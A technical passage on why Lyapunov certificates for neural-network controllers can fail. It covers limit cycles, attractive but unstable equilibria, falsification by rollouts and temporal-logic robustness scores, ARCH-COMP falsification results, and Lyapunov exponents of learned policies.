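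The gap can be much larger than the error in the controller's output. If the loop is x_{k+1} = ax_k + b with |a| < 1, its equilibrium is b/(1 − a), which is 2b when a = 0.5 and 100b when a = 0.99.

Near the goal, a ReLU controller is usually affine, so its output is a linear term plus a constant bias. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) proves asymptotic stability under conditions that include zero bias, but states that a neural controller doesn't satisfy them in general. An engineer can remove the bias by subtracting π(0) from the output, but must then verify the altered controller.

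A weaker guarantee holds without that change. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) considers a network that approximates, with error δ, an optimal controller that makes the goal exponentially stable. Trajectories that start close enough to the goal are then ultimately bounded, meaning that they enter a ball around it, with radius proportional to δ, and stay there.

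### A small cycle around the goal

A controller that reacts too strongly can overshoot the goal at every step. Let the plant be x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + u_k, and let the controller push back with 1.6 times the state, up to a limit of 0.15:

x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k − clip(1.6x_k, −0.15, 0.15).

Near 0 the loop is x_{k+1} = −1.1x_k, so the state changes sign and grows by 10% at each step. The growth stops once the controller reaches its limit, and the state ends up alternating between 0.1 and −0.1. Only 0 and isolated starting states that lead exactly to 0, such as 0.3, avoid this cycle.

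A Lyapunov function would have to decrease at each step of the cycle, so it would need both V(−0.1) < V(0.1) and V(0.1) < V(−0.1), which is impossible. A region too small to contain the cycle has no Lyapunov function either, because the goal itself is unstable.

The loop still stays close to the goal. The function x² falls at every state with |x| > 0.1, and no state with |x| ≤ 0.1 moves farther out than about 0.103. Every trajectory therefore ends up within 0.104 of the goal and stays there. If the task allows an error of 0.2, this controller is good enough.

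In *Converging outer approximations to global attractors using semidefinite programming*, Schlosser and Korda (2020) list dead zones, backlash and quantisation among the effects that can keep a controlled system from settling at a point. They compute a region guaranteed to contain the global attractor, which is the smallest closed and bounded set that all trajectories remaining in the permitted region approach at a common rate. For the differential equations they study, there is a smooth function that is zero exactly on this set and decreases along trajectories everywhere else. A search for a strict Lyapunov function that is zero only at the goal can therefore fail even though one exists for a larger set.

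Proving convergence to the cycle itself is harder. Edwards and colleagues explain that in continuous time one can prove this with a function that never increases and whose derivative is zero on the cycle. In their experience, however, it is impractical to synthesise such a function without knowing where the cycle is.

### A goal that is stable but not attractive

A ReLU network can output exactly zero over a whole region. Suppose that the plant is x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, which stays where it is without a push, and that the controller is

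π(x) = −½ ReLU(x − 0.05) + ½ ReLU(−x − 0.05).

Outside the band |x| ≤ 0.05, the controller halves the distance to the band at each step. Inside the band it does nothing, so every state there is an equilibrium and no function can strictly decrease throughout a neighbourhood of the goal. But x² never increases, so the goal is stable, and the squared distance to the band shrinks at each step outside it, so every trajectory converges to the band. The controller therefore brings the state within 0.05 of the goal but doesn't remove the remaining error.

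Eigenvalues alone can't identify this case. Reed College's *Math 322 Homework 10* adds different nonlinear terms to the rotation ẋ = −y, ẏ = x, whose eigenvalues are ±i. For V = x² + y², the three resulting systems have

V̇ = −2(x² + y²)², V̇ = 2(x² + y²)² and V̇ = 0.

Trajectories converge to the origin if V̇ is negative and diverge if it is positive. If V̇ = 0, trajectories near the origin circle it forever. All three systems have the same linear part, so checking only the eigenvalues can't distinguish convergence from divergence.

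### A second attractor inside the region

In the saturated loop of the first section, the second fixed point repelled nearby states, and trajectories that started beyond it diverged. A second equilibrium can instead attract nearby states. In the PolarNet example, trajectories from positive states below 0.558 reached the goal, while those from states above it settled at 0.903. A search over a region containing 0.903 must fail, although none of those trajectories diverges. The goal may still be asymptotically stable, in which case a search over a small enough region around it can succeed.

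The second attractor may also be a cycle, which solving g(x) = x doesn't reveal. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) reports periodic orbits that stay a fixed distance from the desired equilibrium in pendulum controllers given by simple formulas. It warns that a controller's mean return, its average score over many test episodes, can mislead because it may not reveal such orbits. Simulations started near equilibria can also miss a cycle. *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021) calls an oscillation hidden if no trajectory starting sufficiently close to an equilibrium converges to the oscillation.

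Bhat and Bernstein (2000) prove in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion* that if the plant can rotate freely, no continuous closed loop has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium. *Hybrid control, Manifolds and Kupka* explains why. The motion towards a stable equilibrium continuously shrinks its region of attraction to a point, and a full circle of angles can't shrink to a point continuously. So with any continuous controller for such a plant, either the goal is unstable or there is some starting state from which the system never reaches it.

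For example, θ̇ = −sin θ turns a body towards angle 0 from every angle except 180°, where the body stays. A search for a Lyapunov function over all angles therefore fails. The function V = 1 − cos θ has V̇ = −sin²θ, so it is a Lyapunov function on the circle with 180° removed.

### An equilibrium that attracts every trajectory but is unstable

The rotating system from the first section is harder to recognise, because every simulation converges. In polar coordinates it is

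ṙ = r(1 − r), θ̇ = sin²(θ/2),

with the goal at r = 1, θ = 0. Removing the origin from the state space leaves a system in which every trajectory converges to the goal. We can picture θ as the heading error of a boat that can only turn left. If a gust leaves the boat slightly short of its heading, a small turn corrects the error. If the gust pushes it slightly past, the boat has to turn almost all the way round.

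The angle has an explicit solution. The derivative of cot(θ/2) is −θ̇/(2 sin²(θ/2)) = −½, so for a start at angle θ₀

cot(θ(t)/2) = cot(θ₀/2) − t/2.

A trajectory that starts at a small positive angle reaches the far side of the circle when the cotangent is zero, at time 2cot(θ₀/2), or about 4/θ₀. For starts with r = 1, this gives the following times:

| Start angle θ₀ | Time to the far side | Time of return to within 0.1 of the goal | Largest distance from the goal |
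|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 80 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 440 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 4,040 | 2 |
| −0.1 | never | never leaves | 0.1 |

Starting closer to the goal delays the detour but doesn't make it smaller. A short simulation may miss it. After 100 time units, the state that started at 0.001 has moved only to about 0.00103 and seems to be resting at the goal. A long simulation also ends near the goal, so a test that checks only the final state never detects the instability. The engineer has to record the largest distance from the goal during each run, and use longer runs for closer starts.

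To see that no Lyapunov function exists, suppose that V is one, and let v > 0 be its value at the point on the circle with angle 0.1. Every trajectory that starts on the circle at a smaller positive angle later passes through that point. V decreases along each trajectory, so it is greater than v at all those starting points. But V is continuous and zero at the goal, so it is less than v at starting points close enough to the goal. The same argument works with any smaller angle in place of 0.1, so no Lyapunov function exists on a smaller region around the goal either.

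The region of attraction of a stable equilibrium can always be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. This state space is a plane with a hole, so it can't be shrunk that way, and any equilibrium that attracts all of it must be unstable.

We can still prove convergence in two parts. The function (r − 1)² has derivative −2r(r − 1)², so every trajectory converges to the circle, and the formula for the cotangent shows that the angle converges to that of the goal. The controller therefore reaches the goal from every start, but it may first move two units away. That may be acceptable in open water but not beside a wall.

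Some sources use the word "stable" for such a system. The University of Pisa's *Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* calls the goal quasi-asymptotically stable, and *The birth of the global stability theory* calls a system globally stable if every trajectory tends to the set of equilibria. Global stability in that sense doesn't imply that the goal has a Lyapunov function.

### Why small perturbations destroy the example

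The goal is an equilibrium only because θ̇ falls to exactly zero there before becoming positive again. Suppose a rounded weight or a biased sensor adds a small constant η to θ̇.

If η is positive, the angle never stops increasing, and every trajectory approaches a cycle around the circle. One lap takes 2π/√(η(1 + η)) time units, or about 628 for η = 0.0001. The state spends roughly 87% of each lap within 0.1 of the goal, so a simulation stopped at a random time would usually appear to have converged.

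If η = −0.0001, the goal splits into two equilibria, at angles of about −0.02 and 0.02. The first is asymptotically stable and has a Lyapunov function near it, and the second is unstable. Trajectories that start just past 0.02 still travel around the circle before they settle at −0.02.

A practice sheet from the University of Utah calls the same transition in a similar system an infinite-period bifurcation, because the time for one lap grows without bound as the system approaches the transition. A trained controller is unlikely to sit exactly at the transition, so this behaviour probably comes from a slow cycle or a slightly displaced stable equilibrium.

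Convergence to the circle is more robust. Schlosser and Korda note that small changes to a system can't make its global attractor much larger. On a ring-shaped region around the circle, the global attractor is the whole circle, which already contains the long detour. Small changes can, however, greatly enlarge the set of points where trajectories finally settle. Here that set grows from a single point to the whole circle as soon as η becomes positive.

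### Vinograd's example

Removing the origin may seem artificial, but an equilibrium can also be attractive and unstable on the whole plane. Mureşan (2001), in *Global Attractivity Without Stability for Liénard Type Systems*, traces the first planar example to Krasovskii in 1953. Vinograd's better-known example followed in 1957. In a form plotted in a University of Illinois notebook, it is

ẋ = [x²(y − x) + y⁵]/D, ẏ = y²(y − 2x)/D, where D = (x² + y²)(1 + (x² + y²)²),

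with both velocities zero at the origin. On the positive y-axis these equations reduce to ẋ = y³/(1 + y⁴) and ẏ = y/(1 + y⁴). A state just above the origin therefore moves upwards, almost exponentially at first, while drifting slowly to the right. After it crosses the line y = 2x, ẏ becomes negative and the trajectory turns back towards the origin.

Mureşan extends work by Hara and gives conditions under which Liénard systems behave the same way. These systems are a standard family of equations for oscillators whose friction depends on position.

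## Searching for trajectories that fail

When a search for a Lyapunov function on a region D fails, an engineer can simulate the closed loop to look for a trajectory that starts in D and never reaches the goal. If one exists, a better search would have failed too.

### Random rollouts

A rollout is a simulated trajectory from a chosen start. Suppose that a share p of the starts in D fail, and that an engineer draws N starts from D independently and uniformly at random. Each draw misses the failing starts with probability 1 − p, so all N miss them with probability

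(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−pN).

The right side falls to 5% when pN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If p were 3/N or more, the chance of seeing no failures in N rollouts would therefore be at most 5%. In this sense, N rollouts without a failure show at 95% confidence that the failing share is below 3/N.

With 10,000 clean rollouts, the bound on the failing share of starts is 0.0003, so a small failing set is still possible. If the true share is 10⁻⁵, the chance that 10,000 rollouts all miss it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. The engineer would need about 300,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. When Dai and colleagues tested their quadrotor controller from 10,000 random starts, it failed from 4 of them. If the true share was 4 in 10,000, a test with 1,000 starts would have had a 67% chance of finding no failure.

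Small failing sets become much harder to find as the number of state variables grows. For example, the failing starts might fill a ball of radius 0.1 inside a box with sides of length 2. With two state variables, the ball occupies 0.8% of the box, and a few hundred rollouts will almost certainly find it. With six, as in a planar quadrotor, it occupies about 8 × 10⁻⁸ of the box, and 10,000 rollouts have less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

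*Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (2021) warns that random simulation can miss nonlinear effects, and gives the example of several F/A-18 fighters lost to a loss-of-control motion now known as the falling leaf mode.

The 3/N bound applies only to the distribution from which the engineer drew the starts. It also requires fresh starts for each controller. If the engineer retrains the controller until it passes on a fixed list of 10,000 starts, those starts are no longer an independent test. Even when the share of failing starts is zero, some starts can still fail. In the system θ̇ = −sin θ from the previous section, only the start at exactly 180° fails, and a random draw will practically never produce it.

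### How long to simulate

The calculation assumes that we can tell a failed rollout from a successful one, but a rollout has to stop at some step. Compare the loops

x_{k+1} = x_k − x_k³ and x_{k+1} = x_k + x_k³,

both started at 0.001. The first converges to 0 and the second moves away from it. In either loop 1/x_k² changes by only about 2 per step, from an initial value of a million. After 1,000 steps the states are 0.000999 and 0.001001. A test that asks whether the state is still close to 0 passes both loops, and a test that asks whether it has come within 0.0001 of 0 fails both. The second loop needs about half a million steps to move far from 0, and the first needs about 50 million to come within 0.0001 of it.

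The difficulty remains even when convergence near the goal is exponential, because a trajectory can first spend many steps elsewhere, such as near the second equilibrium of the saturated loop. After 20 steps, the trajectories that start at 1.999999 and 2.000001 are both still within 0.004 of 2, although only the first converges to the goal.

If the engineer has certified a set around the goal, however small, any trajectory that enters it will converge, so the simulation can stop there. In the saturated loop, |x| ≤ 1 is such a set. Runs that don't enter the set before the time limit remain undecided, and a longer limit may resolve some of them.

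### Writing convergence as a score

Falsification uses what earlier rollouts revealed, which random rollouts don't. It scores each rollout by how far it stayed from violating a requirement, then looks for starting states with lower scores. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues explain in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* that this turns the search for a bug into an optimisation problem.

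Most tools express the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on a trajectory over time. The formula □_[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every time from a to b, and ◇_[a,b] φ means that it holds at some time in that interval. Convergence concerns an infinite future, so the engineer replaces it with a finite requirement: the state must reach a ball of radius r around the goal by time T and stay there until the end of the simulation at time H. This is the same as being in the ball at every time from T to H, so the formula is

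□_[T,H] (‖x‖ < r).

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, give the standard rules for turning such a formula into a score, which the field calls its robustness. For the condition ‖x‖ < r, the score at step k is r − ‖x_k‖. For □ we take the smallest score over the interval, and for ◇ the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. The score for convergence is therefore

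ρ = min over T ≤ k ≤ H of (r − ‖x_k‖) = r − (the greatest distance from the goal between T and H).

A positive score means that the trajectory met the requirement, and a negative score means that it violated it. The saturated loop gives these scores with r = 0.1, T = 20 and H = 30:

| Start | State at step 20 | Score | Converges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.000003 | 0.1000 | yes |
| 1.9 | 0.00005 | 0.0999 | yes |
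| 1.99 | 0.003 | 0.0973 | yes |
| 1.999 | 0.13 | −0.03 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | −1.9 | no |
| 2.001 | 5.3 | −193.7 | no |

The start at 1.999 has a negative score even though its trajectory converges, because the trajectory takes 18 steps to fall below 1 and has little time to shrink further by step 20. If the simulation is accurate, a negative score proves that the trajectory was outside the ball at some time between T and H, which refutes the claim that every start in D meets the deadline. It doesn't prove that the trajectory never converges, and it is even weaker evidence about whether the goal is stable. Papers on falsification call a trajectory with a negative score a counterexample, but this is different from a counterexample to a candidate Lyapunov function.

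If the lowest score found is positive, the search has found no violation, which proves nothing about the starts it didn't try. The 3/N bound doesn't apply here because the optimiser chose each start using the results of earlier ones. To get that bound, an engineer has to run a separate set of random rollouts.

The choice of T matters so much that *Underminer* (Balkan, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) treats detecting non-convergence as a problem of its own. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) describes the tool, which uses only the inputs and outputs of the system under test. It first separates convergent from non-convergent trajectories with a "convergence classifier function", which can be based on temporal logic, a Lyapunov function or machine learning, as the engineer chooses. It then generates new tests by sampling or with an optimiser. Unlike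 a fixed deadline, a classifier can take the trend of a trajectory into account, so a slow but steady decrease over the whole run could count in favour of convergence. The verdict is still only a judgement from finite data, and the two cubic loops above show how small the evidence can be.

### Minimising the score

The methods for lowering the score differ mainly in how they choose the next start. Simulated annealing tries a random start near the current one. It always moves there if the score is lower, and if the score is higher by Δ, it moves with probability e^(−Δ/τ). The temperature τ falls over time, so the method can leave a local minimum early on but rarely later. Evolutionary methods such as CMA-ES draw a population of starts from a normal distribution, keep the ones with the lowest scores, and refit the distribution to them.

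If the plant model is differentiable, the engineer can also compute a gradient through the rollout. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of x_T to the start x_0 is a product of Jacobian matrices (matrices of partial derivatives), one for each step:

Dg(x_{T−1}) · … · Dg(x_1) · Dg(x_0).

For the saturated loop these are single numbers, 1.5 where |x| > 1 and 0.5 where |x| < 1. A rollout from 1.9 spends six steps above 1 and the next fourteen below it, so the derivative of x_20 is 1.5⁶ × 0.5¹⁴, or about 0.0007. The derivative has the right sign, since moving the start outwards raises x_20, but it is tiny, and it is even smaller at smaller starts. In the table, the score likewise hardly changes between 1.5 and 1.99, and then collapses within a hundredth of a unit.

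A search that relies on this score may therefore wander on a plateau. Minimising −log₁₀|x_20| instead often guides the search better because it compares distances by their ratio. For trajectories starting at 1.5, 1.9 and 1.99, log₁₀|x_20| is about −5.5, −4.3 and −2.6, increasing clearly towards the edge of the region of attraction. The engineer can search with this quantity and still use the original score to decide whether a trajectory violates the requirement.

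The minimum in the score causes another difficulty for gradient methods, because its slope jumps when a different time step becomes the worst one. Kötz and colleagues replace the minimum of m numbers a_1, …, a_m by the smooth function

−(1/κ) log(e^(−κa_1) + … + e^(−κa_m)).

The smoothed minimum is never above the true minimum and is at most (log m)/κ below it. They use κ = 2, so with 100 equal values the smoothed minimum is 2.3 too low and can be negative when the true score is well above zero. This is one reason they recompute the exact score on the real system before accepting a violation.

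After a search finds a violation, it's useful to know whether nearby starts also fail. *Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems* uses repeated simulations and statistical hypothesis tests to extend one violating case to a neighbourhood of them. A violation that persists under small changes to the start is a more serious problem in practice than one that occurs only at a single start, such as an angle of exactly 180°.

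### Learning how starts affect later states

An engineer may also want to steer a trajectory to a particular state, for example one near an actuator limit or just outside the ball. Goyal and Duggirala (2020), in *NeuralExplorer*, train a network to predict how the start must change for this to happen. Let ξ(x, t) be the state that a continuous-time loop reaches at time t from the start x. The sensitivity

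Φ(x, v, t) = ξ(x + v, t) − ξ(x, t)

is the change in the later state when the start moves by v. The inverse sensitivity answers the opposite question and gives the change in the start that moves the state at time t by v.

Any two recorded trajectories provide training data for the inverse sensitivity at every time step, since their starts and later states are known, so no simulation backwards in time is needed. Goyal and Duggirala typically used 30 or 50 trajectories per system. To reach a target z at time t, their algorithm simulates a trajectory from a random start, measures the gap between its state at time t and z, and uses the network to estimate how far to move the start to close the gap. Because the estimate is approximate, the algorithm repeats these steps from the new start.

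They tested the algorithm on 14 systems, two of which had neural controllers. For each they chose 10 targets and averaged over 500 runs:

| System | Relative distance to target after 1 iteration | After 5 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (2 state variables) | 0.08–0.22 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Quadrotor (6 state variables) | 0.10–0.67 | 0.02–0.13 |

Five simulations per target is few for a system with six state variables. But the test measures how well the method reaches states that other trajectories can reach, not how well it finds unsuspected failures.

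Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, made the method more reliable by training the network only on small changes. At each step the algorithm tries to close a fraction s of the remaining gap w, and at regular intervals it simulates a new trajectory to correct the accumulated error. A short calculation shows why small steps help. Suppose that the actual displacement differs from the intended one, sw, by at most a fraction η of its length. The new gap is then at most

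(1 − s + ηs)‖w‖,

which is smaller than the old one whenever η < 1. With s = 0.5 and an error as large as η = 0.4, the gap still shrinks by 30% per step and falls below 3% of its original size after ten steps. The network therefore only has to point roughly in the right direction. Goyal and colleagues prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the target under an approximate inverse sensitivity. They evaluated the method on 20 nonlinear systems with neural controllers and up to six state variables, and report up to 65% less training time than for NeuralExplorer. They also report that it found violations in far fewer iterations than S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool that relies on stochastic optimisation.

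The weak point of a search for non-converging trajectories is the choice of target. Every state outside the ball at time T is a possible target, and most of them may be unreachable from D. Failing to reach one of them shows only that this search found no trajectory to it.

### Competition results on neural controllers

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition, compares verification tools on common problems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the falsification results. Each tool had ten attempts per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt.

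One of the systems is a magnet that floats above a coil. A neural controller must bring it to a reference position, which the tester may change during the 40-second run. The requirement is that whenever the position error exceeds a tolerance, a full second within the tolerance must begin no more than two seconds later. The tolerance is 0.005 plus 3% of the reference, and in a more lenient version 4%. The following results are for references that change only twice during the run:

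| Search method | Successful attempts at 3% (mean simulations) | Successful attempts at 4% (mean simulations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10 of 10 (277) | 4 of 10 (358) |
| ForeSee (tree search with CMA-ES) | 10 of 10 (127) | 5 of 10 (809) |
| ConBO-LS (Bayesian optimisation) | 10 of 10 (76) | 0 of 10 |
| GLLMPro (inputs proposed by GPT-5) | 10 of 10 (158) | 10 of 10 (170) |

The means include only successful attempts. ConBO-LS also split its 1,500 simulations among all the magnet's requirements, so its zero isn't directly comparable with the other results. Even so, widening the tolerance by one percentage point changed the outcome for three of the four methods. A controller that passes a falsification test at 4% may still violate that requirement.

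Guided search helps mainly when violations are too rare to find by chance. In a second version of the test, the reference may change more often, with at least three seconds between changes. Random search then found a violation of the 3% requirement after 39 simulations on average, compared with 73 for ForeSee and 367 for ConBO-LS. At 4%, where violations were rarer, random search found none in ten attempts, while ForeSee succeeded in nine.

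None of these violations shows that the magnet fails to settle. A magnet that takes three seconds to settle after the reference changes violates the requirement, but it may still be asymptotically stable for every fixed reference. To test that, the engineer would have to hold the reference constant and simulate for much longer.

The competition's steam condenser comes closer to a test of convergence. A recurrent neural network controls it, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds, a requirement of the same form as □_[T,H] (‖x‖ < r). No tool that tried it found a violation. Ten random attempts of 1,500 simulations each gave 15,000 simulations without a violation, so by the 3/N bound the violating share of inputs is below 0.0002 at 95% confidence. But the input could vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, so the result covers only very small disturbances.

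Part-X, another tool in the competition, estimates the violating share from a statistical model of the score. For the condenser, it gives an upper bound of 0.000027 with one type of input and zero with the other, at 95% confidence and with a budget of at most 2,000 simulations. These bounds are much tighter than 3/N, but they depend on the statistical model. Part-X also gives an upper bound of zero for two other requirements, on a gearbox and on a line of cars, even though it found violations of both in all ten attempts. A bound of zero from this method therefore doesn't rule out violations. Khandait and colleagues don't analyze the bounds in detail.

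### Falsification on a learned model

Each simulation of an industrial system can take hours, and tests on hardware cost even more. Kötz and colleagues therefore search on a learned copy of the system:

1. They run one experiment with a random input and record the trajectory.
2. They train a neural ODE, a network that predicts the rate of change of the state, on all the trajectories recorded so far.
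3. They fit a short formula to the network, so that an optimiser can compute exact derivatives.
4. They search for the input that minimises the smoothed score on this formula.
5. They apply that input to the real system. If it violates the requirement there, the search ends. Otherwise, they add the new trajectory to the data and return to step 2.

The fifth step protects the result against errors in the learned model. A violation that occurs only in the model doesn't count, but it shows where the model is inaccurate and so helps improve the next one. If the search finds no violation, the reason may be the model's errors or the limits of the optimiser.

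They tested the method on the floating magnet, allowing up to 10 experiments per attempt. It found a violation of the 3% requirement in all ten attempts, after 3.0 experiments on average, and of the 4% requirement in all ten, after 2.4. It found a violation of a third requirement, on the first three seconds of the motion, in only six attempts. In the 2024 competition results that they use for comparison, random search needed 39 or 277 experiments for the 3% requirement, depending on the permitted inputs.

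The comparison probably overstates the gain. Kötz and colleagues let the reference change at every step of the optimisation, which is every 0.2 seconds for these two requirements, whereas the competition either requires at least three seconds between changes or allows only two changes. The violating inputs they found change the reference so rapidly that the magnet never has time to settle, which makes it easy to violate a requirement to settle within two seconds. Under the competition's rules, the method might have needed more experiments.

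### Bounding the region of attraction from outside

Failing trajectories bound the region of attraction from outside, while a Lyapunov certificate bounds it from inside. If a trajectory fails, a rollout started from any later state on it also fails, because it follows the same path. No certified sublevel set can therefore contain any state on a failing trajectory.

The gap between the two bounds limits how much a better search could achieve. For the saturated loop, the certificate in the first section with ρ = 3.9 covers all starts up to |x| = 1.97. A rollout from 2.01 moves outwards to 2.015, 2.0225 and beyond. The edge of the region of attraction on that side therefore lies between 1.97 and 2.01, and a larger template or a longer search could extend the certificate there by at most 0.04. If the bounds were far apart, it would remain unclear why the search failed to certify the states between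 them.

Topcu, Packard and Seiler, in *Local stability analysis using simulations and sum-of-squares programming*, also use simulations to choose candidates. Their method applies to polynomial systems and begins by collecting conditions that any suitable Lyapunov function in the template must satisfy. To see how a simulation can supply them, return to the stable linear loop for which the squared norm failed, with the template V = ax₁² + 2bx₁x₂ + cx₂². The step from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) gave the first inequality below, and the next step of the same rollout, to (2, 0.25), adds the second:

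4a + 2b < 0.75c and b > −0.1875c.

V must also be positive, so a and c are positive. Only the ratios of the coefficients matter, so we can set c = 1. The inequalities then confine a to values between 0 and 0.28 and b to values between −0.19 and 0.38. Two steps of one rollout therefore exclude most of the template before a verifier checks any candidate. States on failing trajectories add inequalities of the form V(x) > ρ. All these inequalities are linear in the coefficients of V once we fix ρ, so a linear program can find a candidate that satisfies them or, like the cutting-plane method, rule out the whole template for the set in question.

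The choice of candidates matters because it makes the verification easier. To prove that V decreases wherever V(x) ≤ ρ, a sum-of-squares program can look for a non-negative polynomial s(x) such that

−V̇(x) − s(x)(ρ − V(x))

is a sum of squares. Wherever V(x) ≤ ρ, the product is then non-negative, so V̇ can't be positive. (A small extra term makes the decrease strict.) When both V and s are unknown, their coefficients multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a poor local solution. Once the simulations have supplied V, only s is unknown and the problem is convex. Topcu and colleagues use simulation in this way to avoid part of the difficult joint search, and the final certificate doesn't depend on the accuracy of the simulations.

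Seiler, Balas and Packard note that the sum-of-squares approach requires polynomial dynamics, which a loop with a ReLU or tanh controller doesn't have. The simulation step doesn't require them. The same inequalities can guide the choice of a candidate Lyapunov function for a loop with a neural controller, and a verifier for neural networks can then check the candidate.

### Lyapunov exponents of learned policies

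Rollouts can also reveal how the loop responds to small errors. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, is the average rate at which two trajectories that start extremely close together separate:

λ₁ = lim (1/k) ln(‖x_k − x̂_k‖ / ‖x_0 − x̂_0‖),

where x̂_0 first approaches x_0 and then k goes to infinity. A system with n state variables has n exponents, one for each axis along which a small cloud of starts stretches or shrinks. Their sum gives the growth rate of the cloud's volume. In the saturated loop every converging trajectory has λ₁ = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and every divergent one has λ₁ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

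Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for trained neural policies on seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They trained three controllers per task with each of three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. They then followed small perturbations, initially of size 10⁻⁴, over 1,000 steps from 20 starts. Every 10 steps they made the perturbation vectors perpendicular again and reset their lengths, because otherwise all of them would turn towards the direction of fastest growth. The signs of λ₁ were as follows:

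| Tasks | SAC and TD3 | Dreamer V3 | No control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass, Cartpole Balance, Cartpole Swingup | negative | positive | zero |
| Walker Stand, Walker Walk, Walker Run, Cheetah Run | positive | positive | zero |

Where λ₁ was positive, the sum of the exponents was negative. Young and Pugeault call such loops chaotic because nearby trajectories separate exponentially but remain in a bounded region. In one test, they changed a walking robot's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees in either direction, and the trajectories differed significantly after 50 steps.

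Cartpole Balance is the most relevant task here, since the controller has to keep a pole upright at a fixed position. Under Dreamer V3, the trajectories kept moving within a region of high reward instead of settling. A trajectory that converges to an asymptotically stable goal can't have a positive λ₁ if the loop is smooth near the goal, because the loop's linear part there has no eigenvalue of magnitude above 1. So a trajectory with a reliably positive λ₁ doesn't converge to such a goal, and a Lyapunov search over a region containing that trajectory would rightly fail, even though the pole stays up.

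Looking at the reward wouldn't have revealed this. Young and Pugeault also measured how differences in reward change over time, and found that they shrink on the three simpler tasks, even under Dreamer V3. For the walking and running tasks, a positive exponent is less relevant to Lyapunov functions for an equilibrium, because a walking robot isn't supposed to come to rest. A search for such a function would fail even if the robot's gait were perfectly regular.

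A negative λ₁ means that nearby trajectories approach each other, but not that they approach the goal, so its sign can't replace a test of convergence. The overshooting controller in the previous section ends in a cycle between 0.1 and −0.1. The loop has slope 0.5 at both states, so λ₁ is −0.69, the same as for a trajectory that reaches the goal in the saturated loop.

A negative sum of exponents also does not guarantee that trajectories stay bounded. The linear loop that multiplies x₁ by 1.5 and x₂ by 0.1 at every step has exponents of about 0.41 and −2.30. Their sum is negative, yet almost every trajectory diverges. This loop would count as chaotic if it were judged only by the signs of its exponents and their sum. An engineer therefore has to check separately that the trajectories remain bounded, as they do in the examples that Young and Pugeault plot.

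Estimates of the Lyapunov exponent from finite runs can also have the wrong sign. Starting from 1.999999, the saturated loop spends 35 steps above 1, where the difference between nearby trajectories grows by half at each step. The estimate over those steps is 0.41, but over 1,000 steps it falls to −0.65.

When the exponent λ₁ is positive, the gradient through a rollout of length T grows roughly like e^(λ₁T), so gradient methods for finding failures become useless in long simulations. Rounding errors grow at the same rate. If λ₁ is 0.1 per step, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches size 1 after about 370 steps, and from then on the simulation no longer follows the true trajectory. It may still show the kind of motion that the loop produces, but without a rigorous bound on the error it can't establish where that starting state leads. Young and Pugeault add a penalty on diverging trajectories to the training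 of Dreamer V3, and they report that the resulting policies are less chaotic and less sensitive to noise.

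## Proving that a controller is unstable

A rollout that diverges from the goal strongly suggests that the controller fails, but doesn't prove it. The computed trajectory differs slightly from the true one, and it stops after finitely many steps.

### Why a divergent rollout is not a proof

Rounding alone can change where a trajectory ends. In the saturated loop, the trajectory from 2 − 10⁻¹⁶ falls below 1 after 91 steps and then converges to 0. Double precision can't represent this starting point, because representable numbers just below 2 are about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The computer rounds it to 2, and the simulated state stays there forever. In a chaotic loop, rounding errors can carry almost any simulated trajectory far from the true one within a few hundred steps.

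In continuous time, the simulator also approximates the motion between time steps. Euler's method, the simplest, moves the state in a straight line along its current velocity. Take the loop

ẋ = −0.001x − y, ẏ = x − 0.001y,

whose trajectories spiral slowly into the goal. A straight step along such a spiral lands slightly outside it. With a step size of 0.01, a state that starts at distance 1 appears to be at distance 55 by time 1,000, while the true state has moved in to 0.37. Any step size below about 0.002 gives the right verdict, but an engineer who doesn't know the answer can't be sure that the chosen step is small enough.

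A trajectory may also turn back after the simulation ends. The linear loop that maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.99x₁ + x₂, 0.99x₂) is exponentially stable. But starting from (0, 1), its state moves away from the goal for 99 steps, to a distance of about 37, before it returns.

Finally, the simulator may differ from the plant, for example by leaving out friction or a delay. No calculation on a model can rule this out, but a proof with a safety margin also covers every plant within that margin of the model.

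The methods below avoid the first three problems. Linearisation and Chetaev functions prove that the goal itself is unstable. Escape sets, second equilibria, cycles and validated simulation prove only that some trajectory from the claimed region fails, so the goal may still be asymptotically stable.

### Linearisation at the goal

Suppose the closed-loop map g is continuously differentiable near the goal, and let A be its Jacobian matrix at the goal. Bof and colleagues prove that the goal is unstable if A has an eigenvalue with modulus above 1. In continuous time, the condition is an eigenvalue with positive real part. A ReLU controller on a smooth plant meets the differentiability requirement whenever the goal lies inside one linear piece of the network.

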